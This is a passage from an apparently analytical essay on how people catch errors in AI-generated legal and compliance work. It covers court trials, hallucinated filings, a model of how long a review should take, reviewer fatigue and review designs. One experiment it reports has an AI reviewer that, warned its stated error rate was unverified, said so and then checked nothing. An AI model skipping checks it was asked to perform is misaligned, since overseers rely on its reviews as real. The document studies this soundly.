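Practitioners may check AI work differently from students. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest trial with practitioners, which involved 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan. Most received JudgeGPT, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that retrieves Pakistani statutes and judgments. They were also trained to use it and verify its answers. Smaller groups received either the chatbot with only a general course on technology and law, or the course alone.

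Courts resolved more cases in districts where more judges had the chatbot and the specific training, about 6.3% more at the median level of exposure. Appeals per thousand resolved cases did not rise and may have fallen slightly.

That is reassuring, but appeals are a poor measure of uncaught errors, because a litigant has to notice the mistake and be able to afford a challenge. Mehmood and colleagues also don't yet know how the appeals turned out. They had a language model compare judges' opinions from before and after the training. It rated the later opinion higher in 59% of comparisons for judges who had the chatbot and specific training, against 42% for judges without the chatbot. None of these measures shows how many errors JudgeGPT made or how many the judges caught.

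The training did lead judges to make more requests to improve a text and fewer open-ended legal queries, whose answers are harder to verify. A compliance team could similarly restrict the AI to tasks whose results are easy to check, which might help more than telling reviewers to be careful.

Smaller studies of legal and compliance work also didn't measure what share of AI errors a compliance officer catches. Worledge and colleagues cite a test in which four intellectual property lawyers used a model to check whether software datasets complied with their licences. The lawyers saved a lot of time, but the researchers didn't quantify the change in accuracy. Nielsen and colleagues mention a field study in which 202 legal professionals reported their own productivity. The EQS test of 120 compliance tasks that Holmes describes scored AI models, not the people who would check their work.

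Asking people how carefully they check doesn't supply the missing evidence. John and colleagues surveyed 380 Indian law students about how often they verify AI citations. Students who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. People may start checking after a bad experience, or those who check more may find more fabrications. The survey can't show which.

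### Errors that reached courts and clients

In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for a motion that contained fabricated citations and misquoted statutes, including the Bankruptcy Code. The firm advises OpenAI on the responsible deployment of AI, according to a column in The News, a Pakistani newspaper. A second review inside the firm missed the errors, and opposing counsel found them.

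This case is discouraging because the Bankruptcy Code is public, and checking a quotation against it takes a minute or two. If the second reviewer didn't do that, it is hard to believe the same review would have caught a misread exception.

The firm in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* had a written verification policy, but a lawyer ignored it and the required check wasn't done. At Sullivan & Cromwell, someone did a second review but missed errors. A rule that blocks any filing without a completed check might have helped in *Withers*, but probably not at Sullivan & Cromwell.

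Errors also appear in filings prepared with AI tools made for lawyers. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in *U.S. v. Farris*, decided on 3 April 2026, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. Judges have made similar mistakes. R Street, a US think tank, reports that federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out nonexistent allegations, misstated case outcomes and made-up quotes in them.

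The best-known example from regulatory work is Deloitte's report for the Australian government on a system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. The report dealt partly with whether the government was following its own rules. It cited research that doesn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the problems after publication, and Deloitte produced a corrected version.

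Prickett, writing for Compliance Week, concludes from the case that human oversight is still vital. That seems right, but a firm like Deloitte presumably had some human oversight already. The case doesn't show how many people read the report before publication, what they checked, or how many other errors they removed.

### Why known cases don't give a catch rate

Damien Charlotin, a data scientist and lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of legal decisions in cases where AI produced hallucinated content. It had 1,598 entries by 9 June 2026, of which 1,115 came from the US, according to the Law Gazette (2026). It is tempting to treat such a large number as proof that lawyers don't check, but the number depends on three things that nobody has measured:

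**known cases = flawed drafts × (1 − share that lawyers fix) × share of the rest that someone notices and records**

Very different catch rates can therefore produce the same count. Suppose that someone notices and records half of the flawed drafts that get through:

| Invented figures | Flawed drafts | Fixed before filing | Escaped | Known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful lawyers who use AI a lot | 320,000 | 99% | 3,200 | 1,600 |
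| Careless lawyers who use AI a little | 4,000 | 20% | 3,200 | 1,600 |

The database can't show which row is more accurate, because lawyers rarely publicise the errors they fix. The same problem limits comparisons between groups of lawyers. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* uses Charlotin's database to examine which lawyers submit these filings. If one type of firm appears often, its lawyers may check less, use AI more, or face opponents who look up every citation.

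Known cases also mostly involve errors that are easy to prove. The Law Gazette quotes David Howorth, a director at the document automation company Avvoka, who calls court hallucinations "the most obvious kind of AI error" because a cited rule either exists or doesn't. When an AI misreads an exception to a rule, the result looks like an ordinary legal argument, and a judge who rejects it may never learn that it came from an AI.

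Compliance errors are even less likely to become public. Opponents in court have a strong reason to look for mistakes in a filing, but a company's summary of its duties usually stays inside the company. Without the parallel manual work in Guo and colleagues' trial, the 47 gaps their system missed might have stayed hidden until an inspection or a fine.

Fines are a poor measure too. The November 2026 survey found a correlation between skipped checks and fines, but Enhesa, which apparently sponsored it, has a commercial interest in companies worrying about unverified AI.

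Skipped checks may not be the only reason for the nearly threefold difference in that survey. An overworked team may skip checks and also miss filing deadlines, and a regulator may fine it for something that didn't involve AI. If skipping checks did explain the whole difference, checking would prevent about two thirds of the fines among teams that now skip it.

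## How much one reviewer can check

The research attorneys at the Los Angeles court have about four minutes for a file of roughly 55 pages. Whether that is too little depends on how quickly a reviewer finds defects and how much harm a missed one does. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) combines these two factors in a simple model that gives the best length for each check and the error rate below which checking isn't worth the time.

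### How long a check should last

The model borrows from search theory, which US Navy researchers worked out in the 1940s. Suppose an output contains an error, and a reviewer who hasn't found it yet is as likely to find it in the tenth minute as in the first. Then

**chance of finding the error within V minutes = 1 − exp(−V/k)**

where k is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If k is five minutes, a four-minute check finds 55% of errors and a ten-minute check finds 86%. The last six minutes add less than the first four did.

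Let q be the AI's error rate, R the minutes it takes to repair an error found in review, and c the minutes it costs someone to deal with an error that escapes. During the first minute of a check, the chance of finding an error is about q/k, and finding one saves c − R minutes. That minute is therefore worth q(c − R)/k minutes, and it pays for itself only if

**q > k/(c − R)**

If checking an answer takes five minutes, fixing an error takes ten minutes, and sorting out a missed error takes ten hours, the break-even error rate is 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. If the AI is wrong less often than that, the reviewer would save time by not checking.

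With a less accurate AI, the reviewer should keep looking until the chance that the output still hides an error has fallen to 0.85%. After that, another minute costs more than it saves. The best length of check is k × ln(q ÷ threshold), which gives these results:

| AI error rate | Best length of check | Catch rate | Escaped errors per 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 85 |
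| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 85 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 85 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 85 |
| 0.5% | No check | 0% | 50 |

A more accurate AI therefore saves a careful reviewer time, but just as many errors escape until the AI's error rate drops below the threshold. If the reviewer kept spending 12.3 minutes on each output when the error rate fell to 2%, only 17 errors would escape. On these figures, though, the extra eight minutes per output would cost more than the errors they prevent.

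Making errors easier to find reduces the number that escape. If links to the source text cut k from five minutes to two, then at a 5% error rate the best check time falls from 8.9 minutes to 5.4, and the number of errors that escape falls from 85 to 34. This supports Fok and Weld's case for citations. If k is 15 minutes, as it might be for a misread exception, the best check takes ten minutes and 254 errors escape.

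The result also depends on how large the loss from an escaped error is and who bears it. If the loss is 100 hours instead of ten, the best check at a 5% error rate takes about 20 minutes. Someone who believes, like Yuvaraj, that a lawyer must verify everything is in effect setting c so high that the threshold is close to zero. A reviewer who ignores other people's losses, such as those of a debtor who wrongly loses a case, will stop checking too early.

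### Where the model fails

Lijo assumes that an output has at most one error that matters, that repairs don't introduce new ones, and that reviewers raise no false alarms. Lijo also assumes that the reviewer knows the AI's true error rate and decides in advance how long to look. Some of these assumptions matter little. For example, if the reviewer stops at the first error instead of using all the time, the share of outputs with a missed error still changes little, from 0.84% when the AI's error rate is 2% to 0.60% when it is 30%.

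The assumption that a patient reviewer eventually finds every error is the one least suited to law, because some omissions leave no trace in the answer or its sources. If a third of the errors are of this kind, 418 errors per 10,000 outputs escape review when the AI's error rate is 10%, and 151 escape when it is 2%. In that case a more accurate AI does reduce escaped errors, because it makes fewer of the mistakes that reading can't expose.

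The model also treats a minute of looking as equally productive however rare errors are, which the low-prevalence effect makes doubtful.

### Trusting the AI too much

A reviewer who doesn't know the error rate has to guess it, and guessing too low does more harm than guessing too high. If the true error rate is above 8.5% and the other figures are the same as before, a reviewer who believes the AI is ten times more reliable than it is will spend about 12 minutes less on each output. Once the harm from the extra escaped errors is included, the loss is 33.5 minutes per output. A reviewer who believes the AI is ten times less reliable than it is loses only about seven minutes.

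Lijo tested part of this in an experiment in October 2026, but the reviewers were AI systems, so the results are not direct evidence about people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short briefs, each with nine figures from company filings. It could look up the source of any figure. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes and each error that got through counted as ten hours.

In one part of the experiment, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer this rate, it looked things up in all 40 briefs and no wrong figures got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Using the stated time values, giving the reviewer the false 3% rate saved 21 minutes per brief but lost 135 minutes per brief.

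Warning the AI to treat the stated error rate as unverified didn't help. In 26 of 40 reviews with this warning, the AI called the rate unverified and then checked nothing. In another part of the experiment, the stated rate was always true. There the AI nearly always checked either all nine figures or none, although the formula implies that checks should get gradually longer as the error rate rises.

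A study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which Lijo discusses, may show a parallel among people. Consultants worked on a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and some training in how to use it took 26.2 minutes, and 60% were right. They may have trusted GPT-4 too much. But as Lijo points out, they may also have checked little because an error in an experiment had little consequence for them.

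### What the Los Angeles court would need

The Los Angeles court sends up to 30,000 debt-collection requests a year to its staff for review, according to Worledge and colleagues. At four minutes each, 30,000 requests would take 2,000 hours, or 1.3 full-time reviewers if each can spend 1,500 hours a year on checking. The trained research assistants who wrote the trial's answer key took 14.1 minutes per case. At that pace, the court would need 7,050 hours, or 4.7 reviewers.

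Both times are imperfect guides. Nobody timed the four-minute checks, and the figure is an estimate based on weekly requests and attorney hours. The research assistants had to record an answer for every part of every requirement, and an experienced attorney might work faster.

AI could close much of this gap. The time savings in the trial imply that students spent about 5.8 minutes checking the seven requirements without AI and 4.3 minutes with it. At those rates, 30,000 requests would take roughly 2,900 hours without AI and 2,100 hours with it. The court now spends close to 2,100 hours, although its attorneys have more than a dozen requirements to check.

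The court's record also suggests that five minutes is too low an estimate of k for this work. The court missed all six major defects in the audit's random sample. If four-minute checks caught 55% of major defects, the chance of missing all six would have been less than 1%. Either such defects take much longer to find, or the attorneys weren't looking for them.

When work is complex, reviewing all of it limits how few reviewers a firm can have. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an answer. At that pace, one person who reviews everything can handle at most 3.7 times as much work as one person without AI, even if the AI is instant. For one reviewer to cover the work of 20 people, a firm would have to make the checks much shorter or leave most of the output unread.

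### Hurry, fatigue and volume

People who have to hurry may rely more on AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with AI advice. The experts saw a ten-second countdown for half the images. Their average reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer).

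Participants abandoned correct judgments in 19 of 280 cases, about 7%, both with and without the countdown. In these cases, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but 19 cases are too few to be sure of that difference. Rosbach and colleagues point out that time pressure in a real laboratory usually comes from a large caseload rather than a clock on the screen.

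A legal reviewer is more likely to work a long day than to have only ten seconds for a decision. In classic vigilance experiments, where people watch for occasional signals, performance often declines after about 15 minutes. EU rules limit airport staff to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening, apparently because of such experiments. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month test of this limit at an international airport. One group of screeners could work for up to an hour, while a control group kept to about 20 minutes. Software inserted images of fake threats into the X-rays of real bags, so the researchers knew how many the screeners should have found.

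Both groups found about 86% of the fake threats. In the group with longer sessions, the detection rate fell over time only when images came quickly. In an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, the rate also fell among screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute, from 94% to 87% after half an hour. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) found no decline over an hour in a simulation, with or without breaks. Screeners in the 2023 study could stop when they felt tired, so the study may understate the effect of fatigue in a job where people can't.

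Differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as time on task, pace, time of day and date combined. If legal reviewers vary as much, a company would gain more from identifying its best reviewers than from enforcing breaks.

Cervical screening is a closer match for a small team reviewing AI output, because software selects what the person looks at. *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) followed three laboratory technicians who used a system that picks out 22 areas of each slide. If any of these areas looks abnormal, the technician examines the whole slide. Over eight weeks, the laboratory encouraged the technicians to work faster, and their average rose from about 88 slides a day to 118.

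The time the reviewers spent on each slide fell from 5.0 to 3.7 minutes, and they examined fewer slides in full. The share of slides they reported as abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%. The share of abnormal cases they missed rose from 3.8% to 7.0%, but this was a rise from only 11 cases to 21 and wasn't statistically significant. The fall in abnormal results is also uncertain, because the paper elsewhere counts 300 abnormal slides among 3,107, which would be 9.7% rather than 8.3%.

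The interviews may be more useful than the percentages. To keep up, the technicians ignored subtle signs that would normally have made them examine the whole slide. Two of them worked to a timer. The technicians also stopped discussing difficult cases with colleagues because it took too long, and sometimes couldn't remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. A lawyer with a long queue could easily ignore subtle signs too, by deciding that an odd cross-reference is probably fine.

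There seems to be no comparable study of how lawyers' catch rates change with the number of AI outputs they review in a day.

### Twice as much code without more reversals

The best evidence that higher volume need not lead to more errors comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, completed changes per developer roughly doubled, changes per reviewer also doubled, and the typical change grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers didn't seem to need more follow-up fixes.

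Reviewers seem to have done about as much careful review as before, and most of the extra work seems to have got a quick approval. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

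Fewer comments could also mean that the code had improved, or that the AI reviewer had already dealt with the obvious problems. He and colleagues can't rule out a loss of quality, because the count of reversed changes leaves out bugs that nobody has found, bugs fixed without reversing the change, and code that works but will be hard to maintain.

Reversals would be an even weaker measure in compliance, where errors are less likely to come to light. If a payroll manual misstates Vermont's two-week exception, nothing will happen until someone who has moved to the relevant kind of state files a claim, and they may not know enough to object.

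A larger body of code shows the same decline in comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 completed changes per quarter. Human reviewers looked at about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. But they wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on both those changes and AI-written ones.

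### Is any numerical limit justified?

Nobody has good evidence for a limit such as 50 statutory answers a day. The number of answers is also a poor measure of workload, because one answer may concern a single wage test and another may summarise the laws of fifty states. A limit based on length, like software engineers' rule of thumb of inspecting no more than a few hundred lines of code an hour, would not suit statutes, because their difficulty has little to do with their length.

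Even in fields with a natural unit of work, official limits can be based on weak evidence. According to Elsheikh and colleagues, US regulators allowed technicians to screen up to 200 slides a day with the imaging system, partly based on extrapolated results. The technician with the highest average, 230 slides a day, had actually screened for only 4.5 hours a day, and the figure was scaled up to eight hours in the manufacturer's trial. ASC (2012), a literature review by a cytology task force, reports that screening more than 100 slides a day can lower accuracy.

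A limit on a reviewer's workload can also go out of date when the equipment changes. In August 2026, Wadsworth Center (2026), New York State's public health laboratory, proposed a maximum of 80 gynaecological slides a day. But *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* found that a newer digital system cut review time from 138 to 70 seconds per slide, while agreement with the final diagnosis remained similar. An AI tool for interpreting statutes might change as much in a few months.

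The US federal rule on cervical slides sets a maximum of 100 a day, but its requirement for individual limits is a better idea. As ASCT (2012) summarises it, the laboratory must base each person's limit on their performance and reassess it at least every six months. The rule also forbids laboratories to use the maximum as a target, a sensible precaution because the technicians in Elsheikh's study treated the suggested pace as a quota even though the researchers had told them it wasn't one.

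### How an organisation could find its own limit

A compliance team could set limits the same way by planting known errors among real outputs. It would vary how many outputs reviewers handle in a day and record the time per output, the catch rate and the false alarm rate. The planted errors should include omissions and misread exceptions, because a test with only invented citations would make almost any workload look safe.

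The results also give an estimate of k. If four-minute checks catch 40% of the seeded errors, then

**k = −V ÷ ln(1 − catch rate) = −4 ÷ ln(0.6) ≈ 7.8 minutes**

and ten-minute checks should catch about 72%. If they catch only 50%, the reviewers probably can't find some of the errors with the materials they have, however long they look. They need a better search tool or a checklist more than a lighter workload.

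A small team will struggle to measure precisely how catch rates change with workload. It needs about 93 seeded errors at each of two workloads to reliably distinguish a catch rate of 70% at one from 50% at the other. Setting limits for individual reviewers is even harder. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 seeded errors, the measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%.

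The team also has to decide what it wants to minimise. Suppose a reviewer has six hours a day for checking, k is five minutes and 5% of the outputs are wrong:

| Outputs reviewed a day | Minutes each | Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 10 | 86% | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 90 | 4 | 55% | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 180 | 2 | 33% | 3.0 | 6.0 |

The fastest reviewer catches the most errors and also approves the most. Rewarding reviewers for the number of errors they catch would therefore encourage them to skim. The table also overstates how many errors a skimmer catches, because it assumes that the search begins at once. If reviewers first need two minutes to understand each question, the one who handles 180 outputs a day catches no errors.

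Limiting a reviewer to 36 outputs a day reduces escaped errors only if the remaining outputs wait for a reviewer, or if the company can tell which ones are least likely to be wrong. If the AI produces 180 outputs a day and the company uses the other 144 without review, about 7.4 errors escape, which is more than if the reviewer had skimmed all 180.

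## Review designs that raise the share of errors caught

A team that can't hire more reviewers or reduce the volume can still change what its reviewers see, in what order, and how much work software does beforehand. Researchers have tested several such changes, but mostly on members of the public answering general questions.

### Put the source text beside the claim

An AI tool can support an answer by explaining it or by citing the source it used. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two by giving 308 Americans hard factual questions, such as whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young, along with answers from an invented assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

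| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Minutes spent on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 33% | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 17% | 22% | 1.05 |
| Sources | 32% | 27% | 1.39 |
| Explanation and sources | 23% | 20% | 1.44 |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones but added about 30 seconds per wrong answer. With both an explanation and sources, people rejected only 23% of the wrong answers, about as many as with no support, but they rejected fewer right ones. The catch rates are low partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong without help.

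Most of the 308 participants (189) never opened a link, and some said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. A reviewer who trusts an answer just because it has a citation is no better off than one with no citation.

People look at the evidence much more often when they can open it in the same window. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people judge an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, with the two documents behind each verdict one click away. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Explanations made people less thorough here too, with 55% to 57% of those who received one opening every document, compared with 83% of those who did not.

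When the AI's verdict was wrong, participants still used it 36% of the time. Everyone in the experiment had the documents, so the results can't show how much the documents helped. Rejecting a verdict was also easy, because participants could ask for more research instead.

For statutes, the strictest version of this design requires the quoted source text itself to support the sentence the AI writes. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) calls this a quoted answer. Westlaw AI's claim that Alaska may deduct food stamp debts from unemployment pay would fail this test, because none of the four provisions it cited authorises the deduction.

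Quoted text helps reviewers catch invented rules and misreadings, but it does little to help them catch outdated law. Vermont's expired wage test would pass a check against the quoted text, because only its date is wrong. Quoted text also does nothing to help reviewers notice a provision that the AI never found.

### Make the reviewer answer first

A *cognitive forcing* step makes a person think before agreeing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, may have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first one. Reviewers of AI output typically have to record their own answer before seeing the AI's.

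In the best-known experiment, by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in 2021, forcing steps reduced over-reliance more than ordinary AI explanations did. The most effective steps were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. That is a problem for a compliance team because annoyed reviewers can type "yes" in the first box and move on.

Later results are mixed. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites a study of steps that made people read the material first, highlight passages or form their own view, and notes that forcing steps may sometimes worsen automation bias.

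In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, all 192 participants committed to an answer and a probability before they questioned the model, and they still missed most of its errors. No group skipped this step, so it may have helped a little. The researchers also had half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. These participants moved less towards the model's original answer than the others and did better when it was wrong.

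Their overall score was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Their final probabilities were also slightly less accurate. But the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so even a useful gain on those questions would barely change the overall score. That gain might be worthwhile where a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm. A £6 bonus for effective questioning made no significant difference.

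In statutory work, the main reason for reviewers to answer before seeing the AI's output is that doing so can expose omissions. A reviewer who has already searched Alabama's code can compare the AI's list of states with their own findings.

Answering independently first takes longer because the reviewer repeats much of the AI's work. If an independent answer takes 25 minutes and an ordinary check takes eight, a reviewer with six hours can cover 14 outputs instead of 45. Reviewers can also abandon a correct answer after seeing the AI's wrong one, as the pathologists did in about 7% of cases. The team should therefore keep the first answer on file and have a colleague settle any disagreement.

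### Split the provision into questions

A checklist makes some omissions visible. A summary of Vermont's rule that never mentions the two-week exception may read perfectly well, but a form with nothing on the line for exceptions looks unfinished. For section 1423, the form might ask:

- Which section defines "exhaustee", and what does the definition require?
- Which benefit years does this wage test cover?
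- What exceptions does the section contain or refer to?
- Does the answer change if the claimant files from another state?
- When did the publisher last update this copy of the code?

Reviewers should have to paste the relevant words or record where they looked, because a tick doesn't show that anyone looked at all.

No experiment seems to measure how much a checklist alone raises the share of errors caught in AI-written legal work. In the Los Angeles trial, for example, both groups had the list of requirements. Williams counts checklists among the procedures that are used in place of evidence, so a team can't assume that having one makes its review effective.

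Longer checklists also take more time. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) cites one US state's timings for reviews in SNAP, the federal food assistance programme. Experienced caseworkers needed under five minutes to check a household's income and about 7.5 minutes for a broader check. A statutory survey has an advantage because a lawyer can write one checklist for a question and use it for all fifty states.

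Software can draft the list too. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, built a prototype for evaluating AI summaries of depositions, the transcripts of sworn testimony taken before a trial. A language model extracts the key facts from the transcript, with page and line numbers, and grades each as present, partly present or missing in the summary, so the lawyer can see what was left out.

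The prototype also checks citations. In one example, a summary puts the value of a life insurance policy at $10 million, and the software reports that the cited passage supports the amount but doesn't mention life insurance.

Farzi and colleagues report no trial with lawyers. The checklist also omits any fact that the extracting model misses, and this gap could be larger with statutes. If the search never fetched section 1421, a checklist drafted from the fetched text might not cover it. That is a good reason to have a specialist write the checklist or at least add to it.

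### Add a second reviewer

If two reviewers each catch 70% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss 9% of errors (30% × 30%), so together they will catch 91%.

Reviewers usually tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose there are 300 errors, and each reviewer catches 95% of the 200 easy ones and 20% of the 100 hard ones. The first reviewer catches 190 + 20 = 210, or 70%. That leaves ten easy errors and 80 hard ones, of which the second reviewer catches about 26. Together they catch 79%, even though neither influenced the other. A third reviewer would raise the total only to 83%.

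More generally, if each reviewer misses a share *m* of the errors and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then

**share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)**

If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors, together they catch 91% when their misses are independent, about 85% when the correlation between their misses is 0.3, and 78% when it is 0.6.

Office routines can make two reviewers more likely to miss the same errors. Both may have read the same AI answer, searched the same database and learned the law from the same colleague. A second reviewer who sees that the first has approved something may also check it less carefully. Sullivan & Cromwell's second review missed errors that opposing counsel then found.

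Lijo's search model gives another reason for caution about adding a second reviewer. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, a six-minute check catches 70% of errors and a twelve-minute check catches 91%. On those assumptions, one person checking for twelve minutes does as well as two independent reviewers checking for six minutes each. A second reviewer catches more errors than the extra time would only if they can find errors that the first can't.

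The two reviewers should therefore do different jobs. One can check whether the cited text supports the answer, while the other does a blind re-review, without knowing what the AI or the first reviewer concluded. The second reviewer could also use a different publisher's copy of the code, so that one outdated copy doesn't mislead both.

A second reviewer adds false alarms as well as labour. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 4% of correct outputs and those mistakes are unrelated, 7.8% of correct outputs will get at least one objection. On 9,500 correct outputs, that is about 745 disputes instead of 380. The team could choose to act only when both reviewers object, but two reviewers with unrelated misses would then catch only 49% of the errors.

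### Let software check first

Some checks need no legal judgment. Software can confirm that a section exists, that a quotation matches the legal code word for word, and that the copy is current. Williams regards citation checking as a well-defined task with adequate tools. These checks take few resources and software doesn't get tired, so people shouldn't spend time on them. But the checks can't show that a real, current section means what the AI claims.

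A second language model can try to catch errors. Litvak (2026) tested how well AI systems do this in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing text and some by deleting it. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. The systems had only the edited papers, just as a legal reviewer may have only the AI's answer.

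Pooling different systems helped much more than rerunning one. When Litvak ran the same model three times, the extra runs found no new errors. But different systems still tended to miss the same errors. The results table has 11 entries, some of them the same model at different settings. If their misses had been unrelated, all 11 would have missed a given error only about 0.015% of the time, so together they would almost certainly have caught all 100. A compliance team would probably catch more errors by checking an answer with a different company's model than by rerunning the model that wrote it.

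GPT-5.5 cost about four cents per planted error caught, but someone still has to read its 512 comments. At two minutes each, that would take one person about 17 hours, or 14 minutes per planted error.

Litvak didn't measure false positives. The papers had flaws besides the planted errors, so a comment that matched no planted error could still be right, but nobody checked those comments. We therefore can't tell from the benchmark how much of those 17 hours a reviewer would waste on incorrect comments. Litvak also used a language model to match comments to errors and checked only some of the matches by hand. The tests ran between March and June 2026, and newer models may do better.

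A checking model should see the material behind an answer as well as the answer. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude analyse 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. They conclude that a combination of controls would address most of the failures: independent judges who read this unused evidence, task requirements fixed at the start, and rechecks of the agents' beliefs against their surroundings.

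STARA's error on Michigan's benefit formula was of this kind, because the tool quoted the words that limited the formula to old benefit years. But the study covered only failed runs, so it can't show how often such a judge would flag good work.

Software could also point out contradictions for a person to resolve. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Most people still missed or ignored the contradiction, so highlighting it might help.

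Reviewers may treat a clean software report as a reason to approve, but checks of citations, quotations and dates don't detect a missing exception.

### Send people only some of the outputs

Routing sends only some of the AI's answers to human reviewers. It saves the most time but also carries the most risk, because nobody reads the other answers. A team can choose which answers to review by how much harm an error would do or by how likely an error is.

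It makes sense to send answers to human review according to how much harm an error would do. In Lijo's model, if an escaped error takes up ten hours, a check saves more time than it uses when the error rate is above 0.85%. If an escaped error takes up 100 hours, that threshold falls to about 0.08%. An answer about a rule that determines whether people get paid can therefore deserve a check even if the AI is wrong only once in a thousand answers. A person, not the AI, should draw up the list of high-stakes topics.

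Using the model's own confidence to choose which answers people review is much less reliable. In John and colleagues' test on Indian contract law, ChatGPT rated its confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 on four of its seven wrong answers, Perplexity did so on nine of 14, and Meta AI did so on all 19. Reviewers who saw only the answers rated 8 or lower would have seen eight of the 40 errors, so even perfect reviewers would have missed 80%.

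Current models also differ greatly in how often they guess instead of declining to answer. AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, consists of hard factual questions that models may decline to answer. According to the firm's November 2026 article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. The firm's October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

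Suppose a model can correctly answer 600 of 1,000 questions, and people see only the questions it declines to answer. If it guesses on 59% of the other 400, 236 wrong answers go out unreviewed. If it guesses on 4%, only 16 do, but people have to answer 384 questions themselves.

A low guessing rate doesn't mean that a model answers many questions correctly. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, 1%, belongs to a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B. The test also requires models to answer from memory, and a system that is given the statute may guess less.

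High confidence can also mislead reviewers who see the output. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the AI's stated certainty was unrelated to whether it was right, yet people used 63% of its high-certainty verdicts and 47% of its low-certainty ones. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites research in which marking the words a model was unsure of reduced over-reliance, but often slowed people down and didn't reliably improve appropriate reliance. A team that uses confidence scores for routing should probably hide them from the reviewer.

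A better signal may be where errors have occurred before. Chohlas-Wood's November 2026 simulation compares this approach with AI flags in SNAP. From October 2027, states that get 6% or more of their benefit spending wrong will have to pay part of the cost, so they have a strong incentive to check cases before paying. The simulation uses federal audit records and tests three methods:

- A statistical model ranks cases by risk, and staff carry out ordinary reviews of the riskiest.
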